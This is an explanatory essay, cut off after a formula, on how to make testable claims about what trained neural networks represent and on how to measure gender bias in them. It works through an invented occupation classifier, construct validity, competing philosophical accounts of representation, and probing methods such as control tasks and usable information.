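# Operational tests for concept representation, skill acquisition and implicit bias in trained neural networks

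## What makes a claim about a network testable

An operational test of a trained neural network specifies what to measure, on which inputs, against which comparison, and which results count as a pass or a fail. Researchers need such tests because they say that a network "represents" a concept, "has" a skill or "carries" an implicit bias, although nobody programmed these properties into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that people specify how models learn, not what they learn. A statement about what a network has learned is therefore an empirical claim that can be wrong, but it is often too vague to test. Gautam (2026), in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, observes that language processing researchers regularly use terms like "bias" and "reasoning" without defining them, although datasets and metrics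 depend on what the terms mean.

### One network, three questions

An invented network serves as the example here. It takes in a short online biography and outputs one of 28 occupations. For a real counterpart, *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, removed the opening sentence that names each person's occupation, and trained several classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They took each person's gender, recorded only as male or female, from the text, where English pronouns reveal it.

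The network turns the words of a biography into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The numbers a layer computes for a particular biography are called its activations. The last layer produces a score for each occupation, and the network predicts the occupation with the highest score.

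The weights start out random. Training feeds the network biographies with known occupations and, after each small batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the biographies, so comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Held-out data are biographies that play no part in adjusting the weights. De-Arteaga and colleagues held out a quarter of theirs for the final test.

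We can ask whether a network trained to predict occupations from biographies represents gender, whether it has learned to recognise occupations or only memorised phrases, and whether it carries a bias. Gender helps to predict occupation, so the activations may contain some trace of it even though it was not the training target. If the weights merely tie "board-certified" to "surgeon", the network will score well as long as surgeons' biographies contain the phrase.

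"Implicit bias" has two meanings here. In learning theory, it is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, many settings of the weights might classify every training biography correctly, some by storing phrases and some by using broader regularities, and the procedure may reach one kind more often. In psychology and fairness research, it is a bias related to a social group that appears in associations or decisions but not in stated views, as when a network recognises male surgeons more reliably than female ones. The two need separate tests, since the first need not involve social groups and applies equally to a network that sorts gravel by size.

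### The six parts of a test

Any of these claims becomes testable once the claimant has specified the object tested, the quantity measured, the inputs or the intervention (a deliberate change to activations while the rest of the computation runs as usual), the comparison, the threshold, and the result that would refute the claim. For the biography network, these specifications might look like this, with invented thresholds.

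| Part | "It represents gender" | "It recognises occupations" | "It carries a social bias" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Activations of the third layer, last checkpoint, five seeds | Whole network, last checkpoint, five seeds | Whole network, last checkpoint, five seeds |
| Quantity | Accuracy of a probe, a small model that predicts gender from activations | Share of correct occupations | Share of male surgeons recognised minus share of female surgeons recognised |
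| Inputs | Held-out biographies without first names and gendered words | Held-out biographies that share no five-word phrase with the training set | Held-out biographies of surgeons, complete |
| Comparison | Accuracy of a guess from the occupation alone | Always answering "professor", the commonest occupation (right about 30% of the time) | No difference |
| Threshold | 5 points above | 20 points above | 5 points |
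| Refuting result | Less than 1 point above, with several kinds of probe | Less than 2 points above | Less than 1 point, on a sample large enough to reveal 5 |

The last two rows deliberately leave a gap between them. A probe that beats its comparison by three points neither passes the test nor refutes the claim, so the tester needs more data. A low score refutes the claim only if the test would have detected the property if it were present, which is why the last row requires several probes or a large sample. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims in interpretability research. A claim is falsifiable only if some test result would refute it, and it is hard to reproduce if the test doesn't state what is being tested.

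Changing a single part of a claim can turn it from true to false, and the comparison is probably the easiest part to get wrong. If a probe guesses gender correctly for 63% of held-out biographies, the network seems to represent gender, because random guessing would get 50%. But occupation and gender are correlated in these data; women make up only 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test set. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy on the same collection, so a probe could do that well on activations that encoded only occupation. Against that baseline, the probe's lead falls from thirteen points to one, which is below the claim's threshold.

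De-Arteaga and colleagues took biographies of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone predicted gender no better than chance. They deleted first names and words such as "she" and "his", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. A classifier that used only which words occur reached 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Because these classifiers learned gender directly from the text, the result establishes that the scrubbed biographies still contain information about gender, but not whether the activations of a classifier trained to predict occupation contain it.

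The choice of inputs can also undermine a test. If the inputs contain gendered pronouns, a probe for gender may succeed only because the activations record that the word "she" occurred, which is much less than most people mean by representing gender.

Thresholds look arbitrary, and some are. One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones, a gap of 16.5 points, and a threshold of 20 would clear it. What tells against 20 is a calculation. Among the surgeons whom the classifier recognises, the share of women is

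$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116$$

The share of women drops from 14.6% to 11.6%, a relative decrease of about a fifth. A recruiter who relied on the classifier would start from a pool even more male than the profession in the data, so a threshold that ignores a gap this large needs justification.

### When two procedures disagree

De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured bias by removing first names, swapping gendered words for their counterparts and counting how many predictions changed. Between 4.6% and 12.2% did, depending on the type of classifier. For a classifier that only ever receives scrubbed text, the count is zero by construction, because no gendered words on the list remain to swap. Yet scrubbing only reduced the gaps in recognition rates, which stayed very large for some occupations. The same classifier is therefore unbiased according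 to the swap test but biased according to the recognition gaps. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) uses another measure for the same 28 occupations, the difference between the log probabilities of the pronouns in a sentence template, and its results need not match either of the others.

One response, operationalism, is that these are different properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces this position to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down and had to ask what "pressure" meant at those levels. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, and Bridgman considered these two different concepts. He accepted one name for both as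 a practical convenience, because the procedures agree wherever both apply.

Defining a property by the procedure that measures it is useful because it forces a researcher who says "biased" to say which procedure would show it. As a full theory of meaning, however, this approach has problems. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that it would endlessly multiply concepts of length and temperature and make a unified science impossible. A second problem directly affects testing: if the procedure defines the property, it cannot measure that property incorrectly. If the swap count defined bias, for example, nobody could ask whether the swap count actually measures bias.

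### Construct validity and reliability

That question makes sense only for a property that means more than any one measurement of it. The standard treatment is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which uses "construct" for an attribute that researchers postulate and that test performance is supposed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. In one of the paper's examples, a psychologist can equate hunger with the time since an animal last ate, but anyone who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will object that this measure leaves out how much energy the animal has burned.

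Cronbach and Meehl's longer example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation itself needs no defence, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Other correlations help to decide between the two. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which should correlate with ambition. The weak correlations are as informative as the strong ones. They call the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network. For "represents gender", such a web might include the predictions that a probe trained on surgeons also works on nurses, that the probe is not tracking age, and that altering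 the information in the activations alters some of the model's predictions.

If two tests of one construct disagree, Cronbach and Meehl say, the fault may lie in either test or in the formulation of the construct, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. This could excuse any failed claim, so they add that a claimant who keeps getting negative results has to give the claim up, because the construct is too loose to yield predictions. In the case of the scrubbed biographies, the fault seems to lie in the construct. "Bias" covered both a response to gendered words and an unequal rate of recognition, which should have separate names, as Bridgman would have insisted.

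Researchers disagree about whether the property must also exist inside the thing tested. On the causal account, which Freiesleben credits to the psychometrician Borsboom, a test is valid only if the property is real and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) finds this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what having "reasoning" would mean beyond behaving in certain ways. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's web of relations. His objection is weaker for a narrow claim such as "represents gender", which concerns activations that a tester can edit directly.

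*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this framework to machine learning. It separates a construct from its operationalisation, the formula used to measure it, and divides construct validity into seven aspects, each a matter of degree. One aspect, discriminant validity, concerns whether a measure unintentionally captures another construct. In the paper's example, American health care programmes for patients with complex illnesses used predicted costs to measure need. Black and white patients with comparable needs had incurred very different costs, because costs also reflect access to care. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. The 63% probe has the same defect on a smaller scale, because it mostly picks up occupation.

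A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whom a scoring model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. With networks, repeating the measurement can mean training with a new seed, using a neighbouring checkpoint or drawing a new sample of biographies. If a probe's accuracy jumped from 55% to 75% between seeds, the tester could say something about a particular run but very little about networks of that design.

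A test can also give repeatable results without measuring what it is meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between the most similar methods of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between the most different ones. They reanalyse an experiment that used an activity wheel to measure hunger and thirst in laboratory animals. Repeated measurements on the wheel correlated 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst. But much of what the wheel measured was specific to that apparatus, since its hunger and thirst scores correlated 0.87 with each other, while its hunger scores correlated only 0.48 with those from an obstruction box.

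### What a result does to a claim

Even when a measurement is valid and reliable, researchers need to state how its result relates logically to the claim. A result is necessary if the claim cannot be true without it, and sufficient if the claim must be true whenever the result occurs. A result that is neither can still be evidence if it makes the claim more or less likely.

Researchers disagree about what counts as representing a concept, and therefore about what a given test shows. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common criterion by which a neuron, a single unit of a layer, represents a concept if its activation can classify that concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) finds that some researchers call an internal state a representation when it carries information, some when the information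 is useful or in a usable format, and some only when the system uses it. If a probe, a classifier trained on a network's activations, can predict gender, that is enough to show representation in the first sense but not in the last. Use still requires the information to be present, since activations that carry no information about gender cannot make the network's predictions depend on it. A probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe may have been too simple to extract it.

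The surgeon gap is evidence, but not proof, that a classifier uses gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural classifier gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations with little or no gap, so a classifier can use gender without producing a gap. A gap can also arise when the classifier does not use gender. Men and women may specialise differently within an occupation, or describe the same work in different words, and a classifier that responded only to those differences could still miss more of the women.

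## What it means for a network to represent something

Whether the biography network represents gender depends on what "represents" requires. The weakest requirement is that its activations carry information about gender. Almost any internal state would meet this requirement, although its advantage is that information has an exact definition.

### Information

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If a variable $R$ takes the value $r$ with probability $p(r)$, its entropy in bits is

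$$H(R) = -\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between $R$ and a second variable $Z$ is the average amount by which learning $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $R$:

$$I(R;Z) = H(R) - H(R \mid Z)$$

Suppose a network reads 100 biographies, 50 of women and 50 of men, and one binary unit is on for 25 of the women's biographies and none of the men's. The unit is on for a quarter of all the biographies, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. It is on for half of the women's biographies, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and always off for the men's, which leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information between the unit and gender is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

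Starting from gender, which has an entropy of 1 bit, gives the same number. If the unit is on, the biography certainly describes a woman. If it is off, which happens three quarters of the time, 25 women and 50 men remain, and the uncertainty is 0.918 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.689 bits, and 1 − 0.689 is again 0.311. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, consider the absolute amount not very useful and divide it by an entropy. Dividing by the entropy of gender gives the unit's sensitivity, the share of the uncertainty about gender that it captures, which is 31%. Dividing by the entropy of the unit gives its specificity, the share of its variability that gender accounts for, which is 38%.

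Representation, unlike mutual information, isn't symmetric. A map of Toronto represents the city without the city representing the map. If carrying information were enough for representation, then whenever a unit's state carried information about the gender of the person described, that gender would also represent the unit's state.

Information is also everywhere. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Baker and colleagues mention green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight, and cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell simultaneously carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture.

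Some of these correlations disappear under a better comparison. In Pohl and colleagues' example, a researcher looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples in a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe, so a response to colour also carries information about ripeness. The researcher can hold colour fixed and measure the information that remains, $I(R;Z \mid N) = H(R \mid N) - H(R \mid Z,N)$, where $N$ is colour. Comparing a gender probe with a guess from occupation serves the same purpose. But this conditional measure is still symmetric, and it doesn't show that anything uses the information.

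Processing can preserve or destroy information about the input but cannot add any, a result known as the data processing inequality. The text of a biography therefore carries at least as much information about gender as any layer computed from it. If representing something only meant carrying information about it, a network could only lose representations from layer to layer, but researchers usually describe it as building them up.

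### What to add to information

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and restates them for language models. She divides a network at some layer, so that the earlier part turns an input into activations and the later part turns the activations into an output. The activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

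- **Information:** they carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input.

To show that a model uses information, removing that information must have a specific kind of effect. If a model continues "the man with the children" with "is", removing the information about singular and plural should make "is" and "are" about equally likely. A switch to "was" wouldn't count. Harding calls the criteria "building blocks" of a theory rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, though she allows that practitioners could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

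Yetman's concern is whether language models work with representations at all or only look up memorised responses. An internal state of a system represents a feature if four conditions hold:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can base its behaviour on that information. A map that its owner could only use to soak up spilled milk would fail here.
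- **Behaviour:** exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- **Role:** the state is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. However, Yetman also argues that the map does not represent the factory's ink because it plays no role in any ink-related behaviour. This argument works only if role is a necessary condition.

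Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for part of a model, such as a single unit, to represent a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it.

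Many published claims do badly by this standard. Freiesleben reviews network dissection, a method that compares the image regions where a unit is active with the regions where people have marked a concept. Its developers counted a unit as a detector once the overlap reached 4%, and even their best examples reached only about 30%. When they later removed units, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 units that the method matched to "airplane" in one network would probably do little harm. That inference is weak, because when units duplicate one another, removing all of them can do much more harm than removing any one. The results are stronger evidence against representation in single units, his main target, than against representation in groups of units.

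Baker and colleagues found three usages of "representation" in the literature and decline to choose among them. They number these as levels: a state carries information (Level 1); the information is useful, in a usable format, or both (Level 2); and the system actually uses it (Level 3). Level 2 covers two of the four aspects they distinguish, usefulness for the system's goals and usable format, and a state can have one without the other. A rat looking for food in a maze may have easily readable information about the texture of the walls, which is useless to it until it tries to climb out.

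In their view, the levels answer different questions, so higher levels are not better. Level 2 can explain how a system might perform a task, and Level 3 can explain how it actually does so.

The levels also show how readers can misunderstand a paper. At a 2024 conference, the group asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representation and which they used in print. Some thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that even authors often take "represents" in their papers to mean more than their evidence supports.

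### Does representation depend on a task?

Harding defines representation relative to a task, which she treats as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The task determines how often each input occurs, which affects mutual information, and it sets the standard for judging whether interfering with the activations makes an output better or worse. Harding stipulates the task so that she does not have to settle whether a model's internal states have meaning independently of human interpreters. As a result, her criteria can establish only that a network represents gender for a given task.

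Yetman considers this restriction too severe for a general account. Yetman argues that a representation should help to explain behaviour across all the tasks to which the feature matters. Someone with a map of Toronto can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also from any other point in the city to any other. A claim restricted to one task explains behaviour only on that task, so it loses much of its value. Yetman adds that this is not a serious fault in Harding's project, which is about particular applications.

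A map can plausibly serve many purposes. Whether a network's internal states can too should be tested by experiment rather than assumed in the definition of representation. A network might use gender to separate nurses from surgeons and for nothing else. Pohl and colleagues note that the brain may represent some features only when a task requires them, so a state that is absent in other tasks may still be a representation.

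Yetman's version also requires a choice of this kind. Somebody has to decide which behaviour is "related to" gender and which disturbances it must survive. Baker and colleagues observe that much depends on how the task is described. In their example, wall texture is irrelevant to the rat if its task is to solve the maze, but may be relevant if its task is to find food.

Harding's restriction seems the safer starting point for testing, because a general claim that rests on one task goes beyond its evidence, but results from several tasks can together support one. Yetman's unrestricted claim has the advantage of predicting more. If the biography network represents gender without qualification, gender should also matter when someone retrains its last layer to predict something else, such as salaries, whereas Harding's claim is compatible with either result.

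### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Harding's third criterion is that activations must be able to misrepresent an input. It is meant for explaining failures, which are often the reason people want to explain a network. In her hypothetical example, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model has treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if activations can represent a part of speech that the word does not have. It can be tested by changing the activations so that they indicate a noun, while leaving everything else alone. The model should then rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical. Activations with no information about parts of speech could not misrepresent the word's part of speech, because they would not represent it at all.

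Unlike information, a representation can be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever one can learn from the causal history of a thing, so information is always true. A rock carries information just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example of misrepresentation in a small network that performs an equality task. Part of the network tracks whether two inputs are the same, but in one case it represents two different inputs as the same, which may help explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

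Yetman argues that accurate representations can reliably lead to failure, and mostly inaccurate ones to success, depending on the procedure that uses them. Someone who aligns an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with a map that shows only the highways correctly as with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and that a list of criteria for representation can leave misrepresentation out.

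The first conclusion follows from the examples, but the second doesn't. Calling the highway map inaccurate concedes that a map can be wrong, and Harding's criterion requires only that possibility. Yetman also objects that knowledge represents the world yet cannot be false. But a piece of knowledge is presumably also a belief, and that belief could have been false. It would then still have represented the world, though it wouldn't have been knowledge.

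The upside-down map is a bigger problem for Harding's criterion of use. Suppose someone swaps the output labels "nurse" and "surgeon" in the trained biography network. The earlier layers work exactly as before, but the network now gets most nurses and surgeons wrong. If it relied on gender to tell them apart, removing the information about gender will improve its answers, because they move from reliably wrong towards chance. Harding requires the removal to make the output worse, so her criterion wrongly implies that swapping two labels made the network stop using gender, and therefore stop representing it. Yetman's condition avoids the problem because it requires robust behaviour, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. Harding could repair her criterion by asking whether removal changes the output in the expected way, regardless of whether the score falls.

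Baker and colleagues call what goes wrong with the upside-down map "misuse". Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of an object, even though the visual system preserves information about its location. Fixing a network's error requires knowing whether the fault lies in the activations or in how later layers use them.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a layer of the biography network carries easily readable information about gender, but the next layer's weights cancel it, so nothing later depends on it. Pohl and colleagues imagine something similar in the brain, where one area only receives spillover from the area that performs the task. The network can count as representing gender under Levels 1 and 2, but not under Level 3 or the accounts of Harding and Freiesleben. It also fails Yetman's role condition. The stricter verdict seems right for explaining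 the network's current answers, but it would mislead a company planning to retrain the network for another purpose because, as Baker and colleagues point out, retraining requires only that the right information is present in a usable format.

Some information can be read only with a complicated decoder. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but extracting it takes much more processing. An encrypted file is similar, and Baker and colleagues suggest that it represents its contents only for those who have the key. A Level 2 analysis that allows only linear decoders, which work from weighted sums of the activations, finds no representation of objects in the retina. At Level 3, the retina can count as representing objects because the rest of the visual system uses its signals.

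Yetman's conditions seem to include the retina too. By the same conditions, the first layer of the biography network would already represent everything that the network later works out from the text, because it carries that information, the later layers exploit it, and the first layer is a cause of the resulting behaviour. There would then be little point in asking at which layer a representation appears. Adding a condition on format would make the question meaningful again, but it would require an assumption about what the later layers can decode.

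Harding makes such an assumption in her test for use. She suggests considering only the smallest linear probes that succeed, but adds that these limits are open to revision. They would need revising here. An intervention has to reduce the information available to every successful permitted probe, so if no permitted probe succeeds, every intervention trivially meets the requirement.

Baker and colleagues ask readers to suppose that a brain area responds to face-like objects, such as some electric outlets, exactly as it does to faces. (The study from which they took their pictures did find differences.) At Level 1, the response accurately represents "a face or something face-like", so there is no error. If a researcher assumes at Level 2 that the goal is to find other people, the response to an outlet is a mistake. Harding also counts it as a mistake by stipulating a task, though she notes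 that some philosophers would not call it misrepresentation when the system works properly and the problem lies in its surroundings.

Yetman's account has a problem here because it drops both the task and the possibility of error. The state carries information about both faces and the wider category, and it enables robust behaviour towards both, so it appears to represent both. Yetman could answer that greeting someone is behaviour related to faces and not to outlets. But this answer appeals to what the behaviour is for, which Harding's task was meant to specify.

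Evidence that a network uses an internal state does not settle what that state represents. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and triggers the snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, raises the same doubt about image classifiers, which may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

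The same problem could arise in the biography network. Its activations for a man who directs a women's health clinic might match those for a woman, either because they misrepresent his gender or because they correctly record the word "women". We can't tell which from a single biography, but a varied set can help. Gender is the better interpretation if the activations respond in the same way to "she", female first names and sorority membership, and are wrong only in cases like the clinic director's. If they respond only to "women", the network has just detected a word.

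| Account | Readable information that nothing uses | Information that needs a complicated decoder | Same response to faces and face-like objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | Not a representation | A representation if the later layers use it, but a linear test could not show this | Represents faces and is wrong about the others, if the task is to find faces |
| Yetman | Not a representation, if role is necessary | A representation if the system itself can decode it | Appears to represent both faces and the wider category |
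| Freiesleben | Not a representation | Not a representation unless some part coactivates with the concept | Represents faces approximately, if removing it impairs face recognition |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 1 | A representation | A representation | Represents "face or face-like object", without error |
| Baker and colleagues, Level 2 | A representation if the information is useful or usable | Not in a usable format, if only simple decoders count | Represents faces and is wrong about the others, given the goal of finding people |
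| Baker and colleagues, Level 3 | Not a representation | A representation if the system uses it | Wrong when it causes behaviour that only a face would justify |

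## Testing whether information about a concept is present

A probe tests the weakest requirement for representation, that activations carry information about the concept. To probe the biography network for gender, a researcher keeps its weights fixed, runs it on several thousand biographies labelled by gender, and records the activations of one layer, say the third. The researcher then trains a separate classifier to predict gender from the activations for most of the biographies, and measures its accuracy on the rest.

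The simplest classifier for this job is a linear probe. From the layer's activations $h_1,\dots,h_d$ it computes

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

and predicts "woman" if $s$ is above zero. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Larger probes have hidden layers of their own, so they can also pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures. The trouble is that a large probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from activations that merely preserve the input. If the third layer did nothing except pass on the words of the biography, such a probe could learn by itself which words go with which gender. It would score well although the network had contributed nothing.

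### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They took a set of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, and assigned one at random to each word in the vocabulary. Each word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so "love" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

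Suppose a large probe reaches 97% on the real labels and 85% on the control, and a small one reaches 95% and 60%. Their selectivities are 12 and 35 points. The small probe is much worse at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 95% is better evidence about the network than the large probe's 97%.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the rest of the sentence. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units gained 0.1 points on the real tags but reached 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain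 probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

A control has to match the shortcut that a probe might use, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. Selectivity against this control averaged 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, and was positive for all 50 probes.

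In the biography network, occupation corresponds to position. A researcher can shuffle the gender labels within each occupation, which preserves the occupation's share of women but makes the individual labels arbitrary. On held-out biographies, a probe trained on the shuffled labels can do no better than guessing from occupation, which is about 62% accurate. The probe that scored 63% therefore has a selectivity of one percentage point.

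However, this kind of control doesn't measure memorisation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels across whole sequences. On one task, its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. That rules out a leak through position. But memorising shuffled labels doesn't help a probe predict the labels of new sequences, so a control probe of any size should have scored about 50%.

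There are also objections to the original version. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for accuracy on the control. The random tags depend on the identity of the word, which activations usually contain, so accuracy on the control reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can recognise words from the activations.

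Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ask why memorisation should count against a probe, since learning words is largely memorisation. They point out that the best "probe" for a random-tag control is a lookup table with no learned parameters. These objections seem right about language but less damaging to the control's purpose, because a researcher who wants to know what the network contributed still needs to know whether the probe could have memorised the answers from its own training data.

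### Why mutual information cannot be the criterion

Measuring mutual information directly would seem to avoid the argument about probe size. If $Y$ is the property and $X$ the activations, any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(X;Y) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H_q(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that remains when the probe predicts it from $X$, including any excess caused by the probe's mistakes. A better probe tightens the bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however large. Choosing probes by selectivity leads to the opposite advice.

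But they also show why the true mutual information would be useless for comparing layers. By the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about a property than the input does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, the activations determine the sentence, so they contain as much information about the property as the sentence does. This mild assumption should hold for most untrained networks too. The true mutual information would then be the same for a trained layer, a random one and the raw text.

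Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show how probe results can differ from this theory. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word the same list of numbers in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so BERT provided 0.16 bits more information. In Turkish, BERT appeared to provide 0.13 bits less. BERT's activations cannot actually contain less information than fastText's numbers, because the activations determine the word and the word determines those numbers. The negative figure comes from training probes on limited data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure "ease of extraction", but they do not define it.

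*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) explains why standard information theory is a poor fit for probing. The theory defines entropy with respect to the true distribution, so it implies that more examples add no information and that processing the data never helps. In practice, both help when training a classifier.

### Limiting what the probe can do

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the predictor into the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is what the best permitted predictor leaves:

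$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

The term $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct answer $Y$ given activations $X$. Usable information is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about $Y$ when only predictors in $\mathcal V$ are permitted: $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

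For example, suppose two units are each on for half of the biographies, independently of each other, and the person is a woman when exactly one of them is on, and a man otherwise. Together the units determine gender, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information with it. But a linear probe scored on the probabilities it assigns can do no better than give every biography a 50% chance of describing a woman, so the information usable by linear probes is 0. (The choice of score matters, because a linear probe with a hard cut-off could still classify three of the four combinations correctly.) If the next layer has a unit that is on when just one of these two is on, and off otherwise, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

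Computation can therefore create usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) agrees about the quantity but disputes that description, arguing that nothing is violated because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea to usable information beyond a baseline, which for gender would be occupation. Researchers must still justify their choice of $\mathcal V$. Linear probes are a reasonable stand-in for the biography network's next layer, since that layer also begins with weighted sums. They are harder to justify for a language model, whose later layers can combine information from many words.

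Another reply to the problem counts effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next one, and they repeat this until Bob has everything. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks, $n$ examples in the first block, and $q_i$ for the probe trained on all the blocks before block $i$, the total length is

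$$L = n\log_2 K+\sum_{i=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } i}\log_2\frac{1}{q_i(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

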